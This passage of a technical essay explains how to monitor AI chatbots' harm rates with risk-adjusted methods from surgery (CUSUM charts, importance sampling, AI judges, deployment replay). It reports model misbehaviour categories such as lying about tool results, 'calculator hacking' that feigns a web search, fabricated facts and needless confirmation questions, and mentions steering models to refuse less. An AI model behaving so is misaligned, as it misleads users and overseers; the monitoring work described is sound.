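| Hate | 24 of 329 (7.3%) | 13 of 921 (1.4%) |
| Self-harm | 12 of 106 (11.3%) | 6 of 1,144 (0.5%) |
| Sexual | 47 of 189 (24.9%) | 11 of 1,061 (1.0%) |
| Violence | 19 of 230 (8.3%) | 14 of 1,020 (1.4%) |
| Any of the four | 109 of 854 (12.8%) | 32 of 396 (8.1%) |

Responses were harmful for 12.8% of harmful prompts and 8.1% of other prompts, so a single label for whether the prompt was harmful predicts surprisingly little. But a particular kind of harm is 5 to 24 times as likely to appear in the response when the prompt contains the same kind. This suggests that a risk model should distinguish between kinds of request and, if the data allow, predict each kind of harm separately.

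The result also depends on how severe a response must be to count as harmful. Of the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts, 29 had low severity. For one of the other three, the prompt simply stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument, and the model added a description of crushed fingers and broken bones. If only medium and high severity counted as harm, the harm rates would be 5.0% after harmful prompts and 0.8% after safe ones, so the request would predict harm much better.

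These percentages don't apply to real traffic, because the annotators deliberately wrote many harmful prompts. All the pairs are also single exchanges in English.

Hu and colleagues do not compare the two models' unadjusted harm rates because the models answered different prompts, 289 for GPT-4 and 961 for GPT-5.1. In their appendix, they describe the assignment as random, which would prevent a systematic difference in the mix of prompts but not a chance one. After standardizing for prompt severity, they estimate harm rates of 11.8% for GPT-4 and 11.2% for GPT-5.1. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to +5.1 percentage points, so either model could be considerably safer. They do not adjust for the kind of harm, even though sexual prompts led to harm more than three times as often as hateful ones.

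### Conversations and agent runs

A heart operation is one case with one outcome, but a conversation may last fifty turns, and an agent may take hundreds of actions on a single instruction. The operator therefore has to decide what counts as one case, and that choice can determine whether the harm rate appears to rise or fall. Suppose an update makes the chatbot more engaging, so that the average conversation grows from 10 turns to 30, while the risk per turn falls from 2 to 1 per 100,000. The harm rate then halves per turn but rises per conversation, from about 20 to 30 per 100,000. Similarly, an agent that splits the same work into twice as many actions halves its harm rate per action without becoming any safer.

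Pinterest faces a similar choice. Its prevalence figures are shares of views, and in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) suggest also reporting the share of daily users who see at least one violating item.

Treating each turn as a case also brings back the problem of inputs shaped by the system. If a chatbot starts partially answering dangerous questions that it used to refuse, users will ask more follow-up questions. A risk model that uses the conversation so far will rate those follow-ups as risky and raise the expected harms, which hides part of the chatbot's deterioration.

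One way to avoid this is to treat the whole conversation or agent run as the case and predict harm using only what was known at the start, such as the first message and the tools the user made available. The predictions will be less accurate, because an attacker who starts with innocent questions will look like any other user. But if the chatbot becomes easier to manipulate over several turns, the extra harms will raise its harm rate relative to the prediction.

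### How many harms are enough

Because the chance variation in a count of independent harm events is about its square root, a rate based on n harms has a relative standard error of about 1/√n. With 100 harms that is 10%, and a 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors each way, fixes the rate to within about 20%. Getting within 5% takes about 1,500 harms. For the hypothetical chatbot, this means:

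| Stratum | Harms in baseline month | Margin after one month | Months to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, English | 90 | ±21% | 17 |
| Ordinary, other languages | 45 | ±29% | 34 |
| Adversarial | 200 | ±14% | 8 |
| All requests | 335 | ±11% | 5 |

Few operators keep the same model for 34 months. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the operator finds every harm event and the events are independent. If one attacker causes 50 events in an afternoon, the true margins are wider.

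One remedy is to label more of the risky requests and then correct for the uneven sampling, as Pinterest does. In a year of daily use across three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violating items per label as when sampling by views alone.

Precision improves less than those figures suggest, because the items no longer count equally. In a simulation, weighting the sampling by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and weighting it by the square of the score narrowed it by about another 15%. But weighting by the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. With such extreme weights, a violating item with a low score almost never enters the sample, and when it does, it stands for a huge number of others. When the team made the simulated risk scores less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimates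 remained unbiased.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

An operator can estimate the risk of a particular request by sending it to the baseline model many times and calculating the share of answers that are harmful. The answers differ because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Hospitals cannot measure a patient's risk this way because they cannot operate on the same patient thousands of times.

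In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested models on 313 harmful questions from a public test set, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the questions led to a harmful answer. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% led to at least one. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. Testing one answer per question therefore misses many small risks that would matter when a real service answers many requests.

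Taking 10,000 samples for every request would cost too much, so the team used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change:

estimated risk = sample average of (1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (probability of the answer under the original model / its probability under the unsafe version)

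A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a harm. Pinterest makes the same correction, but for requests instead of answers. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

That check covers only moderately rare harms. A question with a 1 in 10,000 risk produces about one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and the comparison leaves out questions that produced none. The check therefore can't confirm the much smaller risks that the method also estimates, such as 5 in a trillion.

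The wording of a request can greatly affect its risk. The team had another model rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Phi-4's estimated risk on one question about spreading xenophobia rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers within relatively few attempts. A risk model based on language, topic and type of attack would assign the same probability to the original question and its worst rewording. This does not bias the expected harms while the mix of wordings stays the same, but it could if one dangerous phrasing became popular.

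Angell and colleagues also used the estimates from 30% of the rewritten questions to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewordings of the same questions in both groups, so the test does not show that the predictions would be accurate for a new kind of traffic.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how risk varies across a set of requests, which takes less computation than measuring each request's risk precisely. It assumes that the risks follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of requests that have not led to harm after N attempts each is roughly proportional to N^−α, where α is estimated from the data. If α is 0.4 and half the requests have led to no harm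 after 100 attempts, about a fifth will have led to none after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the share that would lead to harm within 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. The fitted curve applies only to the set of requests it came from.

Importance sampling can become inaccurate if the harm policy changes, because the unsafe version may rarely produce answers that only the new policy counts as harmful. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by sampling only from the original model. Their method pauses partway through a batch of answers, copies those that seem to be heading towards harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. When they loosened the definition of a toxic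 story and reused their old samples, most versions of the method gave estimates within about 2% of the reference rate, while importance sampling's estimate was 58% too low. An operator that expands its policy could therefore recalculate its baseline without sampling again.

The gain in efficiency was modest. In a test with a tiny story-writing model and a risk of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, while a poorly guided version needed 2.6 times as many. Liu and colleagues' importance sampling estimates varied more between runs than plain sampling estimates would have. Even the reference rate was based on only 13 toxic stories among about a million plain samples.

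In risk-adjusted monitoring, overestimating the baseline risk is more dangerous than underestimating it, because an overestimate raises the expected harms and makes a system that has got worse look unchanged. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on very small language models and found that some often returned zero for the rarest events, while another tended to overestimate them. For an audit of catastrophic risks, however, they suggest that an overestimate may be the safer error.

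## The risk-adjusted CUSUM chart

A standardized harm ratio describes a period that has already ended. In the masked month, when every stratum's harm rate had doubled, an operator who waited for the monthly ratio would learn of the problem only after about 180 more harm events than expected. Checking daily would be faster, but the chatbot's expected harms that month are only about six a day, so daily ratios vary widely by chance and frequent checks produce frequent false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured false alarms from a common way of monitoring an AI judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs. Repeating an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

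A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, accounts for repeated checking. It keeps one running score, updates it after every case, and signals when the score reaches a limit chosen to make false alarms rare. E. S. Page invented the method for factories in 1954. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted it to patients whose risks differ, and this version is now one of the most widely used tools for monitoring surgeons.

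### How the score works

The score X starts at zero. After case t it becomes

Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

where W is positive if the case ended in harm and negative if it did not. When X reaches the control limit h, the chart signals, someone investigates, and the score goes back to zero.

The score can never fall below zero. Without that floor, a long run of good results would push it far down, and if a surgeon then began losing more patients, the score would have to climb all the way back up before anyone noticed.

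The size of W comes from comparing two hypotheses. The first is that the odds of harm are what the risk model predicts, p/(1 − p). The second is that they are R times as high, which makes the probability of harm Rp/(1 − p + Rp). Steiner and colleagues chose R = 2 to detect a doubling of the odds. They used odds because doubling a probability of 60% would give an impossible 120%, while doubling the odds gives 75%.

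W is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of what happened under the second hypothesis, divided by its probability under the first. After cancelling p or 1 − p, this gives

harm: W = log(R / (1 − p + Rp))

no harm: W = log(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

With R = 2, every case lowers the score by log(1 + p), and a harm also raises it by log 2, or 0.693. In the surgical data, a patient with a 2.5% risk of death changes the score by −0.024 if they survive and +0.67 if they die. For a patient with a 54% risk, the changes are −0.43 for survival and +0.26 for death. Each outcome moves the score more when it was less likely.

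### The trainees and the experienced surgeon

The data cover 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. Of the patients, 461 (6.6%) died within 30 days. Steiner and colleagues fitted a risk model to the first two years and ran their charts on the other five. The model's only input was the Parsonnet score, which adds up points for age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors known before surgery. Predicted risks ran from 2.5% for patients with no points to 86% for the patient with the most. The Steiner paper prints the model's slope as 0.77, which would give a patient with 10 points a 98% risk. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, refitted the model and got 0.0768, which matches the Steiner paper's own predictions.

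Trainee surgeons had a death rate of only 2.5%, but they were getting the easy cases. An unadjusted chart set to detect improvement signalled for them around March 1995, and a hospital that believed it might have told its other surgeons to copy them. The adjusted chart showed the trainees doing about as well as expected. For an experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart signalled a deterioration just before the end of 1994, but the signal disappeared once the chart allowed for the surgeon's riskier patients.

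Risk adjustment did not make the comparison completely fair. If a trainee's operation ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior surgeon's. A risk score recorded before the operation cannot correct for this. An AI service that hands difficult conversations to a stronger model would have the same problem if it attributed each outcome to the model that finished the conversation.

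Both examples show the chart avoiding a false signal, but neither shows it detecting a surgeon whose performance had really got worse. The evidence for how quickly it detects a decline therefore comes from calculation.

A signal means only that there were more deaths than the model predicted. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent clinician review those deaths, because the cause may be a risk factor missing from the model or another member of the team. They also suggest running a second chart to detect a halving of the odds of death. If performance has improved, or the model overestimates risk, the first chart takes longer to detect a later deterioration. The hospital should therefore re-estimate the risks when the second chart signals.

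### How long until a signal

The control limit determines the *average run length*, the mean number of cases before a signal. This average should be long when nothing has changed and short when performance has worsened, but raising the limit lengthens it in both situations.

To calculate it, Steiner and colleagues divide the range from zero to the limit into about 250 steps and treat the score as moving between them. In their example they multiply all scores by 60 and round them, so a limit of 4.5 becomes 270, and a patient with the lowest risk moves the chart down 1 step by surviving or up 40 by dying. The risk model and the patient mix give the probability of each move. Among the trainees' patients, 22% have the lowest risk and 2.5% of those should die, so a jump of 40 steps has a probability of 0.22 × 0.025 = 0.0055. Let qᵢⱼ be the probability of moving from step i to step j, and Lᵢ the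 average number of further operations before a signal, starting from step i. Then

Lᵢ = 1 + qᵢ₀L₀ + qᵢ₁L₁ + …

The 1 stands for the next operation, and the other terms are the average wait from the score after that operation, which is zero once the score has reached the limit. Each step has one such equation, and solving them together gives L₀, the average run length from a score of zero. This method is called a Markov chain because each move depends only on the current step. For a chatbot, the steps above are too coarse, since one request with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would always round to no movement. Updating the chart each time expected harms have grown by 0.01, instead of after every request, avoids this.

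With a limit of 4.5, the surgical chart has an average run length of about 9,600 operations when performance is unchanged, or roughly one false alarm every nine years at that centre. If the odds of death double, it signals after 215 operations on average.

Steiner and colleagues compared this chart with a simpler CUSUM that accumulates observed minus expected deaths, adding 1 − p for a death and subtracting p for a survival. With the same false-alarm rate, the simpler chart needed 485 operations to detect the doubling. When performance is unchanged, the log-likelihood score drifts down, but the simpler score has no average drift, so chance alone can raise its total a long way and its limit has to be high.

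There is also a theoretical reason to use the log-likelihood score. A 1986 proof shows that, among charts with the same false-alarm rate, the chart using this score has the shortest average run length after the change it was designed to detect. Woodall, Fogel and Steiner (2015), in *The Monitoring and Improvement of Surgical-Outcome Quality*, point out that the proof assumes identically distributed cases, an assumption that fails when patients have different risks. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, think the chart is probably still close to the best possible.

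### When harms are very rare

When p is small, log(1 + p) is almost exactly p. To detect a doubling, the score for each request is therefore close to

W = 0.693 × (1 if harmful, 0 if not) − p

In the hypothetical chatbot, a harm event from an ordinary English request adds 0.6931 to the score, and one from an adversarial request adds 0.6912. In surgery, the adjustment changed how much each death counted. Here it hardly does, and nearly all of the adjustment comes from subtracting the expected harms. Since the score last left zero, it has been approximately

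0.693 × (observed harms − 1.44 × expected harms)

An operator can therefore compute the chart from two running totals, without knowing which request led to which harm. The formula also shows that the chart will tend to miss an increase in harm that leaves the standardized harm ratio below 1.44. If the ratio settles at 1.3, for example, the score still drifts down on average and reaches the limit only by chance.

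The table shows the average drift per 100,000 requests for the chatbot's three months. The unadjusted chart gives every request the baseline crude rate as its risk, while the adjusted chart uses the stratum rates.

| Month | Unadjusted chart | Adjusted chart |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Riskier month | +1.95 | −2.35 |
| Masked month | −0.86 | +0.69 |

In the riskier month, the unadjusted score climbs at 1.95 per 100,000 requests and reaches a limit of 4.5 after about 230,000 requests, or 18 harm events. That is less than a day's traffic. The operator would start looking for a fault in a model that had not changed. The adjusted score drifts down and stays near zero apart from chance fluctuations. In the masked month it is the unadjusted chart that drifts down, while the adjusted one reaches 4.5 after about 650,000 requests, or two days. (Dividing the limit by the drift slightly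 overstates these times, because the floor at zero cuts short any early fall.)

### Setting the limit for AI traffic

The limit of 4.5 comes from a hospital that did about a thousand operations a year. On a chart for very rare harms, it gives a false alarm for about every 350 expected harms, and the chatbot has 335 of those in an ordinary month. A limit that gave a surgeon nine quiet years would therefore interrupt the chatbot's operator about once a month. The operator needs to start from a tolerable false-alarm rate and work back to the limit. These figures apply to the baseline mix, assuming that the operator finds every harm event and that the events are independent:

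| Control limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 6 days | 12 hours |
| 4.5 | 1 month | 21 hours |
| 6.9 | 1 year | 34 hours |
| 9.2 | 10 years | 47 hours |

Raising the limit from 4.5 to 6.9 makes false alarms twelve times rarer and delays detection by only about half a day, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit while the detection delay grows in proportion to it. As a rough check on the rare-event calculation, Steiner and Woodall found by simulation that a limit of 2.9 gives a false alarm about every 1,300 patients at a 5% risk, or every 65 expected deaths. The rare-event calculation gives 61 expected deaths.

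Few operators find every harm event. If the operator in this example had people label a random 1% of requests, evidence would accumulate a hundred times more slowly. The limit of 4.5 would then give a false alarm every nine years, as it does in surgery, but detecting a doubling of the harm rate would take about three months.

The average also doesn't show how much run lengths vary. A chart that averages one false alarm a year has about a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), a study of a related chart for hospitals, therefore sets its limits so that the chance of a false alarm over six years is 5%. It notes that earlier work on the same problem instead took a limit of 3.5 from the literature. The chatbot's chart would need a limit of about 9.9 to keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% a year.

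A changing case mix affects the false-alarm rate even on an adjusted chart. Wittenberg simulated more than 100,000 patient mixes and found that a change in mix could almost double the expected number of false alarms. The effect is easier to predict when harms are very rare, because the average number of expected harms between false alarms is then the same for any mix, and the chatbot reaches that number sooner in a riskier month. With a limit of 4.5, false alarms would come every two weeks at the riskier month's mix and every two months at the masked month's. Higher traffic also brings false alarms sooner. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* stresses that German hospitals need charts that account for volume, because they treat very different numbers of patients.

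One remedy, described by Woodall and colleagues, is to use simulation to set a new limit after every patient, based on the risks of the patients seen so far. *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* reports that such limits also make run lengths less variable and reduce the effect of errors in the risk model.

Independence between outcomes may be the hardest assumption to meet. If one attacker causes 50 harm events in an afternoon, the score rises by more than 30 and passes every limit in the table, even though the model's general performance has not changed. Woodall and colleagues note that nearly all risk-adjusted charts assume independent outcomes, and they list dependence as a problem for future research. An operator could count all harms from one account on one day as a single event, as long as the baseline used the same rule.

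The choice of R also affects how quickly the chart detects smaller rises. With the limit at 6.9, a chart built to detect a doubling takes about 16 days on average to detect a lasting 30% rise in harms. A chart built for a 30% rise, with its limit reset to keep false alarms at one a year, would take about 9 days. A service with hundreds of harms a month can look for smaller changes than a surgeon can.

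A single chart can also be slow if only one stratum gets worse. Suppose the harm rate for ordinary English requests doubles at the baseline mix and nothing else changes. Total harms rise by only 27%, and the overall chart with a limit of 6.9 takes about 20 days to signal. A chart for English requests alone would take about 5 days. Li found a more extreme case with scores from an AI judge. A test that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall in quality in one topic, however many outputs the team had scored, but separate tests for each topic did. Separate charts add to the false alarms, though. Three charts with one false alarm a year each would together give one every four months.

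### Charts that people can read

Most surgeons find a CUSUM score such as 3.1 hard to interpret, and many prefer the *variable life-adjusted display*, which plots expected deaths minus observed deaths and has no lower limit. At a 5% risk, each survivor raises the line by 0.05 and each death lowers it by 0.95, so 19 survivors and one death bring it back to where it started. O'Neill, Wigmore and Harrison (2015), in *Debate*, recommend the display for general surgery because anyone can build and follow it and it updates after every case. They also argue that a surgeon may not want to wait for statistical significance before thinking about a worrying trend. But they warn against reading the line as "lives saved" or "lives lost", an easy mistake because it is measured in deaths.

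Unlike the CUSUM, the display lets good performance build up credit that can hide a later deterioration. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot causes 20% fewer harms than expected for a month, which gives it a credit of 67 harms. If its harm rates then rise to twice the expected level, the line takes six days to return to zero. Some hospitals add control limits that widen over time, but these make a late deterioration even harder to see.

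O'Neill and colleagues simulated several such failures, and Steiner and Woodall ran the CUSUM on the same scenarios in their reply. The table gives the share of simulated charts beyond their limits at a given operation.

| Scenario | Operation | Life-adjusted display | Risk-adjusted CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate as expected, 5% | 200 | 3% | 3% |
| 2% instead of 1% from the start | 50 | 8% | 5% |
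| 2% instead of 1% from the start | 200 | 21% | 32% |
| 10%, then six deaths in a row | 100 | 32% | 100% |
| 10%, then 12.5% from operation 100 | 200 | 7% | 12% |

The 100% follows from the design. At a 10% risk, each death adds about 0.6, so six in a row add 3.6, which exceeds the limit of 3.4. Because the chart can't fall below zero, six such deaths in a row always trigger a signal, however well the earlier operations went. The last row is a better guide to ordinary use, and both methods missed most of the deteriorations there. A CUSUM built for that smaller change raised the share detected only to 15%.

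Steiner and Woodall suggest showing surgeons the life-adjusted display while a CUSUM runs in the background and supplies the signals. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, combine a display and a CUSUM in one chart. It plots observed minus expected events, so the line rises when results are worse than expected. When the background CUSUM signals, the chart colours the line from the point where the CUSUM score was last zero, using red for deterioration and green for improvement, and gives the excess or shortfall of events since then. An AI operator could use the same display to report "12 more harm events than expected since Tuesday" and start reading logs from the beginning of the red stretch.

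Cordier and colleagues built charts for 45 surgeons in Lyon, whose patients had major complications in 19% of operations. One surgeon's 145 operations ended with 2.5 fewer complications than expected, but within that period the CUSUM detected two deteriorations, with two and three excess complications, and three improvements. The team notes that the major improvements began when the surgeon returned from Christmas and summer holidays. This may be a coincidence, since they noticed the pattern afterwards in a single surgeon's record. The counts probably also exaggerate the real changes, because the chart picks out stretches for being extreme. The chart does not show the CUSUM score, so users cannot see a signal coming, and Cordier and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it feel like a black box.

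### Tests from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have taken a different approach to the same problem. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They propose separate tests for whether the inputs have changed and whether performance has fallen. But their performance test compares overall accuracy at two times, so harder cases could trigger it even if the model had not changed.

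The system most similar in purpose to risk adjustment is *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), which is meant to ignore harmless changes in the inputs. It starts with a set of earlier cases whose outcomes are known, and ranks the model's prediction error on each new case among the errors on those cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. WATCH in effect bets, with a starting stake of 1, that some ranks will come up more often than others. The stake can be expected to grow only if they do. If the alarm is set to go off when the stake reaches 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs, whereas a CUSUM with a fixed limit will eventually raise one.

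To adjust for changes in the inputs, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble current ones. This is close to indirect standardization, which also applies baseline outcomes to the current mix. A second test, on the inputs alone, determines when the reweighting begins and helps diagnose alarms. If only the main test raises an alarm, WATCH attributes it to a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If both tests raise alarms, WATCH attributes them to inputs that have moved too far from the earlier cases for reweighting to work.

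In an experiment on medical spending data, the unweighted version of the test raised needless alarms after a harmless change in the inputs, but WATCH did not. On three datasets with a harmful change, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to raise an alarm, while a rival method with a comparable guarantee took 537, 603 and 803. The advantage was much smaller when both methods used a weaker guarantee like a CUSUM's, which limits only how often false alarms occur. With that guarantee, WATCH took 102, 156 and 143 cases, and the fastest version of the rival method took 111, 154 and 193.

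WATCH could give the wrong diagnosis in the masked month, when the mix of requests and the stratum rates changed together. Both tests might well react, and WATCH's rule would then attribute the change to the inputs, even though the model had become twice as dangerous. Its experiments used tables and images, not language models, and the outcome of every case was known. When 3 requests in 100,000 end in harm, almost every case has the same tiny error, so ranking the errors gives very little information. WATCH does have one advantage over a CUSUM, because it can raise an alarm about requests unlike anything in the baseline, whereas a risk model will usually give them a probability without any warning.

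A "harmful shift" can happen without the system getting worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that combines a few human labels with many from an automated judge to track a system's actual error rate. In its language-model experiment, the deployed model stayed the same, and errors increased because the researchers began sending it questions that another model had got wrong. This monitor would therefore raise an alarm in the riskier month too.

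Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, monitor single conversations instead of rates. A safety classifier scores the conversation as it unfolds, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They choose the threshold on labelled examples so that no more than a set share of safe conversations trigger an alarm. This rule performed about as well as more complicated sequential tests and usually caught harmful output earlier. It caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset with a classifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in another with a general-purpose classifier.

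The threshold's guarantee holds only if the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the live traffic, so a change in case mix can invalidate it. An operator also could not feed the alarms into a CUSUM as if they were harm events. Even if only 1% of safe requests triggered an alarm, the hypothetical chatbot would produce 100,000 false alarms a month alongside its 335 harms.

### Charting disagreement with an AI judge

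The same risk-adjusted chart can also monitor the AI judge that counts the harms. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) considers AI systems that write medical notes and AI judges that check them. It proposes that clinicians regularly audit a sample of the notes, and that a risk-adjusted CUSUM or a similar sequential test track how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. The paper gives no data on how well this would work.

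Disagreement is much more common than harm, so a chart can detect changes in it sooner. Suppose clinicians audit 100 notes a week and normally disagree with the judge on 5% of them. With a limit of 2.9, the chart would detect a doubling in a little over a week, with a false alarm about every 13 weeks. To adjust for risk, the hospital would need a model of which notes tend to cause disagreement, such as long ones or those from certain specialties. The CUSUM looks safer than the sequential probability ratio test, because Woodall and colleagues advise against the usual restarting version of that test, in which a run of good results can delay a later alarm.

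A signal would not identify its cause. Abou Mrad and colleagues list three possibilities: a change in the judge, the note-writing system, or the mix of cases. The judge can change a lot with little warning. They cite an audit of three commercial note-writing systems in which a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A chart of disagreements also can't detect errors that the clinicians and the judge both miss.

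Li proposes a way to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of outputs, and the current judge keeps rescoring them. Because the outputs never change, only a change in the judge can shift its scores on them. In Li's tests, the method detected an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. When the judge received a stricter prompt that also affected the main monitor, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. However, if both monitors raise an alarm at about the same time, the rule always attributes it to the judge, so it can hide a real deterioration that coincides with a judge update. The fixed outputs grow less like current traffic as the case mix changes, so Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians also keep reviewing new cases.

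## Running the same requests through different models

An operator can also keep a set of real requests and send them to a different model, which is called replay. This is direct standardization done as an experiment, with the stored requests as the reference mix and the new model's answers supplying the rates. Both models receive the same requests, so a different case mix can't explain a difference in their harm rates. Replay needs no strata or risk model, because it compares the two models' answers to each request.

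OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale under the name Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which the company released in June 2026, describe five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
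2. Have the candidate model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. A language model did the grading. The test excluded business customers, developers' traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had withheld their data, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

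### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI also tests new models on *challenging prompts*, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. For nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, OpenAI compared how well replay and challenging prompts predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 (92%) and challenging prompts in 7 (54%). In three of their six misses, challenging prompts predicted neither a rise nor a fall, because no model had failed any of the extremism prompts. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, replay was right in 20 and challenging prompts in 16.

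Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

For GPT-5.4, the team compared replay with the simple assumption that each rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. It scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which is larger the less probable the forecast made the observed count. For a forecast p and K harm events in N answers, the score is

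−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p))

Replay scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A test found no significant evidence that replay was more accurate (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the forecasts, per 100,000 answers.

| Category | No-change forecast | Replay forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
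| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Confirmation hacking (needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average score mostly reflects the common categories. Replay lost the most on fabricated facts. It gained almost as much on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple.

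In the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer than a no-change forecast in 8. That comparison favours replay, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot, and nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be. Still, operators most need warning of large changes, which a no-change forecast can never provide.

### Where the errors came from

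To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations matched those in the real service, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay environment or from chance. They measured the effect of the conversations by comparing this replay with one that ran GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.4.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The actual worst forecast, for *calculator hacking*, was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must explain at least a factor of 8. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The team suspects that the main cause of the error was generating the answers with different software from the live service,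 a mismatch it has since fixed. Its audit was better at discovering calculator hacking than the forecast was at measuring it. Run retrospectively on a replay of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, the audit would have found it before release.

The conversations seem to have mattered more in earlier releases. In the paper's listed rates, GPT-5.1 produced hateful content 20.2 times per 100,000 answers when replayed on GPT-5's conversations and 37.9 times on its own, while the real rate was 38.0. GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content was 37.8 on its predecessor's conversations and 100.3 on its own, compared with a real rate of 88.7. This was the only large change for which replay predicted the wrong direction. Part of the reason may be that stored conversations include the old model's earlier answers, which the new model would have written differently. If GPT-5.2 was more likely to start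 a sexual role-play, its own conversations would contain more role-plays to continue.

OpenAI now reduces errors from the environment by comparing two replays. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it ran the same GPT-5.5 conversations through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of its new models. If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the ratio between them is still correct. The comparison predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with sexual content up by 40% and bad responses on mental health down by roughly 40%. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold for each category without correcting for the number of categories, so one of those changes could easily be due to chance.

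The distortion isn't always the same for both models. An operator could forecast the new model's rate by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's replay rate to the old model's. For GPT-5.4, this would have raised the harassment forecast from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. But it would have lowered the sexual content forecast from 92 to about 81, further from the actual 110.

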